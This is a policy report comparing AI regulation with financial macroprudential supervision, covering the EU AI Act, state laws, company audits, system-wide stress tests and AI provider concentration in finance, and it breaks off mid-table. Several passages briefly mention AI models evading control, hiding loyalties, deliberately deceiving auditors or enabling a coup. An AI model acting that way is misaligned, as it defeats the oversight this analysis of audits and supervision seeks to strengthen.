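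### What AI laws tell developers to look for

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). It will have to assess ChatGPT's effects on elections, health and children, and an auditor will have to check the assessment. The audit won't cover errors that ChatGPT shares with Claude or Gemini.

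The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, this risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can also apply these rules to models below that threshold, based on criteria such as their size, test results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

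The reach criterion is the closest the Act comes to measuring how much an economy depends on a model, but it counts each model separately. If ten models built from the same training data each have 4,000 business users, none meets the 10,000-user threshold, although 40,000 businesses may be exposed to the same errors.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
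- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its hardware from attack.

Unlike the DSA, Article 55 doesn't require a yearly independent audit. Providers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

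An appendix to the Code lists concentration of power among examples of other risks for companies to consider, along with major accidents and threats to democratic processes. A company could respond with a thorough study, including a search for hidden loyalties, or it could decide that its model does not pose the risk and explain why in a few lines. Under the Code, independent evaluators should also test models, with some exceptions, but they test one company's model at a time.

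Two American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

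The words "single incident" exclude most harms that arise from many systems together. If a medical AI contributed to one death at each of 60 hospitals, the total would exceed 50, but no single incident would. The law would also leave out an AI coup that killed nobody and damaged no property.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The amended law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and publish yearly reports. That office could compare companies, but it has little reason to look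 for shared errors or market power because the law focuses on catastrophic harm.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Training calculations that bring a model under the rules | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Concentration of power | An example to consider | Not listed |
| Independent review | Outside tests under the Code, with exceptions | No yearly audit required |

Brundage and colleagues compared these rules with their list of four risks for auditors to assess: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They found that the Code fully covers the first three and partly covers the last, while the two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out the social phenomena.

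### Auditing the whole company

Auditing a whole company would partly make up for how narrow these rules are, because it helps auditors avoid abstraction errors, which means assuming that the whole is sound because one part is. Brundage and colleagues name four kinds. The table gives an example of each, and its last column extends their idea to a sector.

| Error | In one company | In a sector |
|---|---|---|
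| Portfolio blindness | The auditor checks the main model but not a special version that runs in a customer's data centre | A regulator reads the audits of large vendors but overlooks the small one that most hospitals use |
| Configuration drift | After the audit, the company starts sending some requests to a different model | After the audit, a neighbouring petrol station installs the same pricing software |
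| Non-compositional safety | Software combines harmless answers into a harmful plan | Two fair hiring tools reject the same people |
| Boundary mismatch | The public product is secure, but the stored model weights are not | Banks protect their own systems but share a badly protected supplier |

An organisation-level audit addresses the middle column. Brundage and his co-authors propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system, with some access to private information about it. The second takes months and adds interviews with staff in several departments and internal records, including how the company divides its computing power. At the third, auditors work with the company for years and can investigate anything that concerns them. At the fourth, they check continuously for deliberate deception.

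In early 2026, Brundage and his co-authors considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be achievable within months, but they considered the top two not yet feasible. Most outside evaluators of advanced AI had no more access than an ordinary user and often depended on developers' goodwill, whereas auditors under the DSA had a right to the data.

Even at the highest level, the auditors would reach a conclusion about only one company. Brundage and his co-authors write that structural risks, such as economic transformation or people gradually losing skills, "are not a design target" of their list.

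They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Their four categories covered every incident except those that involved less general AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm.

If none of 300 randomly chosen incidents were structural, one could be fairly confident that structural incidents make up less than 1% of those in the database. But that would reveal little about how common structural harms are, because people can report only what they notice. Someone wrongly turned down by ten lenders has no way to know that the rejections share a cause, and each lender sees only one ordinary refusal. Market power is even harder to log because it can grow for years without anything going wrong on a particular date.

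The exclusions also matter because the German petrol stations almost certainly did not use a general-purpose model to set prices, and many hiring tools don't use one either, so their effects would fall outside the list even if somebody reported them. The check is good evidence that the four categories fit the incidents people report about advanced AI, but it gives little reason to think auditors can safely leave the other harms to someone else.

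### Should companies assess systemic risk at all?

The DSA is based on the assumption that companies should assess the systemic risks of their own services. Companies have the data, know what features they plan to launch and can change a design before it harms anyone. Regulators can also use the written assessments as evidence later. In the European Commission's case against Meta, the company's four annual reports are part of the evidence because they show that Meta had identified the risk of scam adverts. Without a duty to write these reports, Meta might have been able to say that it had not known about the risk.

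An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues, by contrast, that deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, should not assess systemic risk. Deployers do often lack the information to do so. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can check its error rate on the hospital's own patients, but can't know how many other hospitals use the same model or whether their other tools would catch its mistakes. If 5,000 employers each spent €10,000 studying whether their hiring tools reject the same people, they would spend €50 million without learning the answer, because none would have another employer's records.

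Developers know much more, such as how many customers they have and which products depend on their models. But they have a conflict of interest when the risk is their own power. A company that reported gaining too much influence would invite regulators to restrict it. Hiring an auditor helps only if the auditor is willing to disagree, and X's example suggests that the company may then look for another auditor.

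A compromise would be for companies to disclose data and let others study structural risks, an idea Brundage and colleagues don't oppose. This seems the most promising division of work. A developer can reliably report its number of business users, its suppliers, its computing power and its model's answers on a common test, and an auditor can verify each without deciding whether they add up to something dangerous. Liberties and EPD similarly ask platforms to publish measurable indicators so that outsiders can check whether a safeguard works.

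Someone else would then have to combine the figures and judge the risk. Companies should still assess the effects that only they can foresee, such as what a planned feature might do to children who use it late at night. By the time a regulator could measure those effects, millions of children might already be using the feature.

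## How financial supervisors look for risks across firms

Finance already has public bodies that collect figures from many firms and assess the risk to the whole financial system. These bodies have worked on this problem for decades, and some can legally demand the data they need. Their record is therefore good evidence of what supervision across firms can find and what it misses.

### Sound banks and a sound system

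Microprudential supervisors check whether each financial firm is sound, and macroprudential supervisors check whether the financial system as a whole is. Bank supervisors were using the word "macroprudential" by the late 1970s, when they worried about how fast banks were lending to developing countries. The standard account of the difference came later, from Andrew Crockett, who ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) compares the financial system to a portfolio of investments. A macroprudential supervisor cares about the performance of the whole portfolio, while a microprudential supervisor gives each investment equal and separate weight.

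Crockett rejected the idea that a financial system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. He thought requiring every institution to be sound was too strict, because the occasional failure of a bank does little harm, and a supervisor who tries to prevent every failure protects badly run firms. He also thought it might not be enough to keep the system stable, because a step that protects one bank may do damage if every bank takes it. For example, it is sensible for one bank to tighten its lending standards in a recession, but if all banks do so, the economy shrinks further and more of their existing borrowers default.

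Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, compared the two approaches point by point.

| | Microprudential | Macroprudential |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate aim | Keep individual firms out of trouble | Prevent distress across the system |
| Final aim | Protect depositors and investors | Avoid lost output in the wider economy |
| Where risk comes from | Events outside the firms | Partly the firms' own collective behaviour |
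| Exposures that firms share | Irrelevant | Important |
| How supervisors set requirements | From each firm's risk upwards | From an acceptable risk for the system downwards |

Under the top-down method, a supervisor first decides how large a loss the system can bear, then sets each firm's requirement according to how much it adds to that loss. Two banks that are equally likely to fail could therefore face different requirements. Borio presents the two columns as extremes and notes that real supervisors mix them.

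Supervisors knew these arguments before the 2008 crisis. Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, reported that the macroprudential view had gained ground since Crockett's speech but still faced analytical, institutional and political obstacles. Losses later spread from specialised investment vehicles to commercial banks, then to investment banks and hedge funds. Crockett had warned that measured risk tends to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when asset prices are high and few loans have gone bad, so checks on individual banks are least likely to cause alarm when the danger is greatest.

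G20 leaders endorsed the macroprudential approach in 2009. In the UK, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for it. The committee's main task is to identify, monitor and reduce systemic risks, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2024).

### Ten banks that own the same bond

Suppose ten banks each hold assets of 100, including 40 of the same bond. Each owes 92, so its equity, the amount left for its owners after paying its debts, is 8. The law requires equity of at least 5% of assets. If the bond then loses 10% of its value, each bank loses 4 and has equity of 4 on assets of 96, or 4.2%.

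A bank in this position can get back to 5% by selling bonds worth 16 and using the money to repay debt, which leaves it with equity of 4 and assets of 80. This works if only one bank does it. If all ten try, the extra supply pushes the price down another 10% in this example before they can sell.

| | At the start | After the bond falls 10% | One bank sells 16 | All ten try to sell and the bond falls another 10% |
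|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 40 | 36 | 20 | 32.4 |
| Other assets | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Debt | 92 | 92 | 76 | 92 |
| Equity | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Equity ÷ assets | 8% | 4.2% | 5% | 0.4% |

The second fall costs each bank 3.6 and leaves it with equity of 0.4. The bank can no longer get back to 5%, because selling every bond it owns would still leave equity of only 0.4 on assets of 60. Even a second fall of only 2.8% would be dangerous, because each bank would lose 1 and have to sell all its remaining bonds to reach 5%.

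An inspector examining one of these banks at the start would find equity well above the minimum. A careful inspector might also ask what would happen if the bond fell by 10%, and would learn that the bank had a workable plan to sell 16. Inspectors at all ten banks could report the same thing. But the ten plans add up to sales of 160, or 44% of the banks' holdings at the new price, and someone who read them together would ask whether there would be enough buyers.

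The size of the second fall is an assumption. If pension funds or foreign investors had cash to spare, they might buy the bonds at a small discount, and the price would hardly move. A supervisor therefore needs to know about possible buyers as well as the ten sellers. In Wagner's model of two diversified banks, similar portfolios were enough to make them fail together. In this example, the banks also add to one another's losses by trying to protect themselves.

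### Testing fifty firms together

An ordinary stress test checks whether each bank's capital would last through a bad scenario. The Bank of England (2024) instead gave about 50 firms the same scenario and studied how their responses would affect one another. It describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world. The participants included banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, and accounted for over 60% of trading in UK government bonds (gilts).

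The scenario lasted ten working days. A geopolitical crisis raised gilt yields by 1.15 percentage points, which means that gilt prices fell. Companies' borrowing costs rose even more, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The Bank then ran two rounds:

1. Each firm estimated its losses and described what it would do, such as borrow, sell or wait. The Bank checked the answers firm by firm, added them up, and compared what the firms expected of one another.
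2. The Bank made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined responses, told them where their expectations clashed, and asked whether they would now act differently.

Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for cash or collateral when an investment loses value. They could meet most of these calls from their reserves, but problems arose when many of them hurried to rebuild those reserves afterwards.

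Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, for example, use borrowing to help pension schemes match their assets to their future pension payments. In the scenario, these funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion. The schemes raised much of it by withdrawing money from other funds, which then had to sell assets. Firms wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of higher-quality sterling company bonds, but banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion, and other buyers would have arrived slowly. The Bank concluded that these bonds' prices might have to fall rapidly before enough buyers appeared.

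The Bank also compared the answers and found plans that would not work. More than half of the fund managers thought they could raise some urgent cash through extra repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. A supervisor who saw only the funds' answers, or only the banks', might have found them reasonable and could not have seen the conflict.

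The gilt market narrowly coped. Sales used up 70% of what banks were prepared to buy before demanding better terms, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. The result soon went out of date. The exercise used balance sheets from October 2023, when hedge funds lent more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed, but a year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that by then a similar shock, combined with a 10% cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could cause up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than doubling the total.

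All these figures come from what firms said they would do, and managers may behave differently in a real shock. The Bank accepts that the exercise can't forecast the effects of one and considers it most useful for learning how firms interact.

In December 2025 the Bank of England began a second exercise on private equity and private credit, in which funds buy companies or lend to them outside public markets. Forty-six institutions are taking part, and the exercise's final report is due in the first half of 2027, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The Bank is also considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

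### Which firms add most to the risk?

A system-wide exercise takes more than a year, so economists have looked for quicker ways to identify the firms that matter most. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, calculate the value at risk of the whole financial sector (the loss it will exceed only with some small, chosen probability) on the condition that a particular firm is in distress. They then compare it with the figure for when that firm is in its normal state:

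- ΔCoVaR = the sector's value at risk when the firm is in distress − the sector's value at risk when the firm is in its median state

If returns follow a bell curve and the chosen probability is 1%, this simplifies to:

- ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × the correlation between the firm and the sector × the sector's standard deviation

If the sector's weekly returns have a standard deviation of 3%, a firm whose returns have a 0.8 correlation with the sector's has a ΔCoVaR of 5.6 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 2.1 points. The formula doesn't include the firm's own volatility, so a firm with stable returns can have a higher ΔCoVaR than one with volatile returns. Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link between a firm's own risk and its ΔCoVaR at the largest US financial firms at the end of 2006.

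The measure needs little more than weekly share prices, which are public, but it can't score an LDI fund because the fund has no listed shares. It is also purely statistical, so a high score doesn't show whether a firm's troubles spread to others or the firm owns the same assets as everyone else. A supervisor would need different remedies for each case.

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, asked whether such measures are reliable enough to decide which banks must hold extra capital. The alternative is a blanket policy that makes every bank hold it. On figures from an international committee of bank supervisors, the blanket policy would cost 0.72% of economic output a year and practically end crises, which otherwise have an expected cost of 2.64% a year. Danielsson and colleagues assume that 10% of banks are risky. If a measure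 correctly identifies a share φ of those banks, then:

- yearly cost of the targeted policy = (1 − φ) × 2.64% + φ × 10% × 0.72%

The first term is the cost of crises caused by the banks the measure misses, and the second is the cost of extra capital at the banks it identifies. Targeting is cheaper than the blanket policy only if φ is above 75%. In data on the 200 largest US financial firms from 1974 to 2012, CoVaR confidently identified 6% of the risky firms, and a rival measure, marginal expected shortfall, identified 39%. At 39%, the targeted policy would cost about 1.6% of output, more than twice as much as the blanket policy.

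These results understate the measures' errors, because Danielsson and colleagues assumed that both measures were correct in theory and counted only the errors from limited data. But the 75% threshold depends heavily on the cost of crises. If crises did no lasting damage, their expected cost would be 0.8% of output and the threshold would drop to 11%. The test also requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because a bank singled out for higher requirements may go to court, as the insurer MetLife did over a similar decision. A supervisor deciding only which firms to inspect first could accept much weaker evidence.

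For capital requirements, regulators use a simpler score. The Basel Committee, through which supervisors from the main economies agree on common standards, compares the largest international banks by size, links to other financial firms, complexity, business across borders, and how hard their services would be to replace. A bank's score is its average share of the banks' total across these five categories, multiplied by 10,000. A bank with a 3% share in every category scores 300 and must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The extra requirement starts at 1% for banks that just qualify and rises with the score.

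This follows Crockett's proposal that requirements should increase with the damage a bank's failure would do, but it is a poor guide to the risk from banks that fail together. The ten banks with the same bond might all be too small to qualify, even though, as Adrian and Brunnermeier point out, several small firms can be dangerous as part of a herd.

### Requirements that rise and fall

Crockett thought that risk grows in good times and does its damage in recessions. He wanted banks to build up defences during a boom and draw on them later. The countercyclical capital buffer applies this idea. It is an extra requirement that a supervisor can raise when lending grows too fast and lower when conditions worsen.

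In the example of the ten banks, if the supervisor cut the minimum from 5% to 4% after the first fall in the bond's price, every bank would pass with 4.2% and none would have to sell. But the banks would then have very little equity, so a supervisor needs to require more beforehand. If each bank had started with equity of 9 instead of 8, it would have had 5.2% after the fall and passed without a rule change.

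The Financial Policy Committee sets the UK buffer. It cut the rate from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and later raised it. In July 2026 it kept the rate at 2%, which it regards as neutral, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE's Financial Policy Committee publishes July 2026 Financial Stability Report* (2026).

Lowering requirements won't prevent a fire sale if firms refuse to use the extra leeway. In the Bank of England's exercise, some firms planned to reduce risk as a precaution even when they were far from any limit, and liability-driven investment (LDI) funds rushed to rebuild the reserves they held above the required level.

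### What supervisors caught and what they missed

Economists can recognise dangerous conditions, but not with much certainty. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) estimated that a country where lending and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years had about a 40% chance of a crisis in the next three years, compared with about 7% in normal times. A supervisor who restricted lending after every such warning would still often be acting when no crisis was going to happen within three years.

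Adrian and Brunnermeier also built a forward-looking version of their measure from features such as a firm's size, borrowing and dependence on short-term funding. With data up to the end of 2006, it would have predicted more than a third of the variation in firms' ΔCoVaR during the 2007–09 crisis. This is evidence that supervisors could have identified in advance which firms to worry about most, though not when the crisis would begin.

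The Bank of England published an assessment of borrowing by non-banks in 2018, and the UK gilt crisis of 2022 arose in that part of the financial system. In September 2022, yields on gilts (UK government bonds) jumped after the government announced large tax cuts. Liability-driven investment funds faced margin calls and sold gilts to meet them, which lowered prices and led to more margin calls. The Bank had to buy gilts to stop the spiral.

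LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in the first three weeks, or roughly £2.5 billion per working day. That is about a fifth of normal daily trading in long-dated gilts, but all of it was selling. Many funds had too little collateral for such a large rise in yields, and pension schemes could not always send more in time. Regulators have since told the funds to hold enough collateral to withstand a rise of about 2.5 percentage points, and the Financial Policy Committee expects schemes to be able to deliver more within five days. Before the crisis, an inspector could have found either weakness by examining one fund, but would not have learned how many others would be selling on the same day.

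In the United States, the supervisors of individual banks also acted too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and the bank failed the next day. Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed within two months. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not fully understood Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had been too slow to make the bank fix the ones they had identified.

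Macroprudential tools did little to make up for this. Many US banks had losses on similar bonds, but the Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenario for 2022 assumed that long-term interest rates would fall. Silicon Valley Bank was also far too small for the Basel Committee's list.

These cases support the common criticism that supervisors tend to act late on risks they have already seen. Private markets may be another example. Worldwide, private equity and private credit grew from $3 trillion to around $11 trillion in a decade, according to the Bank of England. The Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* acknowledges that the Financial Policy Committee had monitored these markets "for some time", and that no economic downturn had tested them at their present size. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up 'shadow banking' stress test* reports that a House of Lords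 committee wanted the Bank to speed up its stress test of these markets, but the governor refused. The Bank can fairly answer that it had to spend months gathering basic data that nobody held in one place, but it is then unclear why it didn't start sooner.

In December 2025 the Bank of England said that risks to the financial system had increased that year, while making its first cut in UK banks' capital requirements since 2008. It considered the banks well capitalised and saw the main dangers overseas and in other parts of finance, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. It will be hard to judge whether the cut was sensible or complacent until the next severe shock.

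There is also some evidence that supervisors can identify important weaknesses in advance, even if they do not remove them. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that weaknesses the committee had already identified made some recent market swings larger. For instance, sales by hedge funds seem to have added to the rise in French government bond yields. But the trouble spread little to other markets, and the UK system held up.

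### Where the data come from

Each of these tools depends on information about individual firms.

| Tool | Data it needs | How supervisors get the data |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide stress test | Firms' investments, debts and plans for a crisis | From the firms, partly by voluntary cooperation, and from trading reports that the law requires |
| CoVaR | Share prices and company accounts | From stock markets and the accounts that listed firms must publish |
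| Basel Committee score | Banks' size, links, complexity and foreign business | From reports that national banking rules require |
| Countercyclical buffer | Lending, asset prices and banks' capital | From official statistics and banks' regular reports to their supervisors |

Supervisors can learn more when they have the legal power to require information. UK rules require firms to report derivatives trades, repo loans and information about investment funds. Bank of England staff combine these records to estimate how much hedge funds have borrowed through different markets, according to the Bank's July 2026 report. By contrast, firms take part in the private markets exercise voluntarily. The Bank can't force private equity firms to join because it doesn't regulate them, according to PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test*. Even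 for gilts (UK government bonds), the Bank has only a limited view of who ultimately owns them.

BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) criticised common indicators of financial health because they only add up data on individual firms, without showing how the risks are distributed or how firms might affect one another. The ten banks, for example, have total equity of 80 on total assets of 1,000 whether they all own the same bond or ten unrelated ones. A supervisor needs each bank's list of holdings to tell these two cases apart.

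Macroprudential supervisors also rely on the supervisors of individual firms to implement remedies. After the gilt crisis, the Financial Policy Committee recommended stronger reserves across LDI funds, but each fund had to build up its own reserves, and the funds' regulators had to check that it did. Toronto Centre's *Integrating Microprudential Supervision with Macroprudential Policy* argues that knowledge of the system should also change how supervisors treat each firm. For example, if an inspector knew that ten banks all planned to sell the same bond in an emergency, the inspector could ask one of them for a different plan.

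## Sector-wide supervision applied to AI

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update required CrowdStrike's software to compare 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and most had to be repaired by hand.

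On October 20, 2025, two automated programs that maintain the internet address of an Amazon cloud database service in Virginia interfered with each other and left the address blank. Other Amazon services that needed the database also failed, and full recovery took about 15 hours. As a result, some Lloyds Bank customers in the UK could not use their accounts online.

AI didn't cause either failure, but a firm that rents an AI model depends on the model's provider in the same way. Suppose 100 firms each buy software from a supplier that has a 1% chance per year of sending out a disastrous update. The table compares two ways the firms could divide their business among suppliers.

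| Chance in a year | All 100 firms use one supplier | Ten suppliers serve ten firms each |
|---|---|---|
| A given firm goes down | 1% | 1% |
| At least ten firms go down | 1% | 9.6% |
| All 100 firms go down | 1% | Practically zero |

As with the ten lenders, auditors examining each firm separately would report the same 1% risk in both cases, and might praise each firm for installing updates promptly. Using ten suppliers makes small outages more common, but it almost rules out an outage at all 100 firms at once.

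An auditor of CrowdStrike itself might have done better, by asking why the company sent this kind of update to every customer at once instead of trying it on a few first. But to foresee the scale of the damage, the auditor would also have needed to know who the customers were and which services would stop if their computers failed.

### Supervising the suppliers that everyone uses

Financial regulators in the UK and the EU now directly supervise some critical third parties, which are outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt the sector because so many financial firms depend on them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that a 2023 law lets the UK Treasury designate such suppliers. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee them jointly. The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act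 (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The Treasury | The EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities |
| First designations | July 2026 | November 2025 |
| Suppliers designated | Nine: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 | 19 on the first list, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, SAP and Deutsche Telekom |
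| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

Both lists include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all rent out AI models through their clouds, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that UK oversight covers only specific services, not a supplier's whole business. A bank that uses Google's Gemini model through the cloud therefore benefits from this oversight only if the regulators count that service as critical. The Treasury expects to designate few suppliers, though the law sets no limit.

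The regulators have said they will work with the suppliers on risks to the whole system, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Financial firms remain responsible for their own arrangements, including contingency plans.

DORA also requires every financial firm to keep a register of its IT service contracts. The EU authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical. Each firm lists its own suppliers, and a public body counts how often each name appears, a step that separate audits leave out.

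### Failures that don't look like outages

Shelby argues that a bank has a serious weakness if it can't operate without an AI system and has no replacement ready, even if the system is accurate, fair and well documented. Auditors who check whether the system is trustworthy may never ask what would happen without it. UK regulators consider this because their rules require financial firms to decide how much disruption to each important service would be tolerable and to stay within that limit.

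Those limits suit outages better than wrong answers. A model can keep responding on time while its decisions get worse, perhaps because the provider has changed it. Shelby calls this "silent degradation" and recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a service can become before they treat it as failed.

Some of these changes are too small for one firm to notice. Suppose 200 lenders use the same model, and each receives 1,000 applications a month and normally rejects about 100. The provider then changes the model, and the rejection rate rises from 10% to 11%. Each lender now rejects about 110, which looks normal because the monthly number often varies by up to 19 in either direction. But the total across all 200 rises from about 20,000 to 22,000. If applicants' results are independent, chance would rarely move that total by more than about 270.

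A supervisor with all the lenders' figures would know that something had changed, but the cause might be a recession rather than the model. Comparing these lenders with others that use different models would help identify the cause. To make that comparison, the supervisor would need to know which model each lender uses and when the model's provider changed it.

### What central banks have found about AI

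In December 2025, the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's macroprudential authority, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. In it, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examine how AI in finance could worsen each of five familiar sources of systemic risk.

| Source of risk | What it means | How AI could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | A firm may have to pay out money faster than it can sell its assets | Investors discover an error in a trusted model and all withdraw at once |
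| Common exposure | Many firms can lose money from the same event | Firms take similar positions because they use similar models |
| Interconnectedness | Trouble at one firm spreads to others | A few AI providers become hubs that link many firms |
| Lack of substitutes | Few suppliers offer an essential service | Changing AI provider in an emergency is slow and expensive |
| Leverage | Borrowing magnifies gains and losses | Faster reactions speed up forced sales |

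Cecchetti and colleagues then list eleven features of AI that could contribute to these five risks. The difficulty of monitoring complex systems contributes to all five. The small number of providers and the similarity of models each contribute to four. These counts don't measure the strength of each effect, and the researchers warn that a feature linked to two risks could be more dangerous than one linked to four.

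They also note that finance had similar problems before AI. The four largest vendors of risk management software hold more than half of the market, and risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks. AI may therefore strengthen an existing tendency to act alike.

The European Central Bank (ECB) examined the subject again in November 2026 in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. For example, if one bank uses a provider's model to detect fraud and another uses it to manage investments, both could lose an important service on the same day. The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The foreword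 to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that public authorities also rely heavily on a small group of outside providers.

UK authorities have reached similar conclusions. Shelby reports that in April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified the concentration of AI providers as a possible systemic risk. The FCA raised the same concern when it began a long-term review of AI in retail finance in January 2026. In May 2026, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyberattacks, but it mainly reinforced what they already expected of firms. Shelby reports that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, has also identified the risk.

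Surveys confirm that firms depend on outside AI, but they provide less information about how much of it comes from the same suppliers. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, about three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI. The three most commonly named model providers accounted for 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. In the latest survey, 53% of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to a firm, used third-party AI (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

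The 53% figure could describe a market with two suppliers or with fifty. Even the 44% figure could be too low, because firms may name the vendor they pay without knowing whose model the vendor's product runs on. Neither figure measures how many important services would stop if a particular model became unavailable.

### Are the existing tools enough?

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude, with qualifications, that macroprudential supervisors can manage these risks with the tools they already have. They recommend adjusting the tools for a faster and more automated financial system. Banks might need more capital and more assets they can sell quickly. Exchanges might need to use circuit breakers, which stop trading after a sharp price move, more often and in more markets.

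But Cecchetti and colleagues also write that the concentration of AI providers and the similarity of models may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". These are two of the most important features on their list, so the "yes" is weaker than it sounds. It is most convincing for financial losses. Extra capital can help a bank survive bad loans that an AI model approved, but it can't restore a payment service whose AI provider is down. They add that they wrote in autumn 2025 and that later advances in AI could require an entirely new approach.

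EU macroprudential authorities also can't regulate AI providers, because the providers aren't financial institutions and most are based outside the EU. The authorities can only influence the banks and funds that buy the models. Cecchetti and colleagues don't think DORA fills this gap. They describe it as covering only critical suppliers' cloud computing, which seems too narrow, since the EU's list of critical suppliers includes telecoms companies and consultancies. But they are right that DORA aims to keep services running, which doesn't help when a working AI model gives thousands of firms the same bad advice.

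Supervisors would also need staff who understand the technology, and they compete for them with banks, hedge funds and technology companies. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that EU countries share the cost, and would prefer supervisors to build their own AI systems, because a supervisor that relies on commercial tools may come to trust the industry's assurances. A supervisor that used the same model as the banks might also make the same mistakes.

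### A proposal to supervise AI developers like banks

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a scheme for supervising AI developers directly, modeled on the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. It would begin with the AI systems that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and few rules apply to them. Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass each report to a group of specialists. Each system would also be scored to determine how much extra testing and restriction it needs.

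The main score estimates how far the damage could spread if a model misbehaved:

- effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1. A model has an autonomy of 1 if no other in the sector is more autonomous, and a reach of 1 if no other is more widely used.

Mehta gives the example of a research agent with about 400 users inside one company. The agent can use many tools and write to a system that feeds the company's other products. The developer has disclosed only some of the agent's permissions, so the coordinator estimates its autonomy and reach as ranges. The cautious estimate uses the top of each range.

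| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
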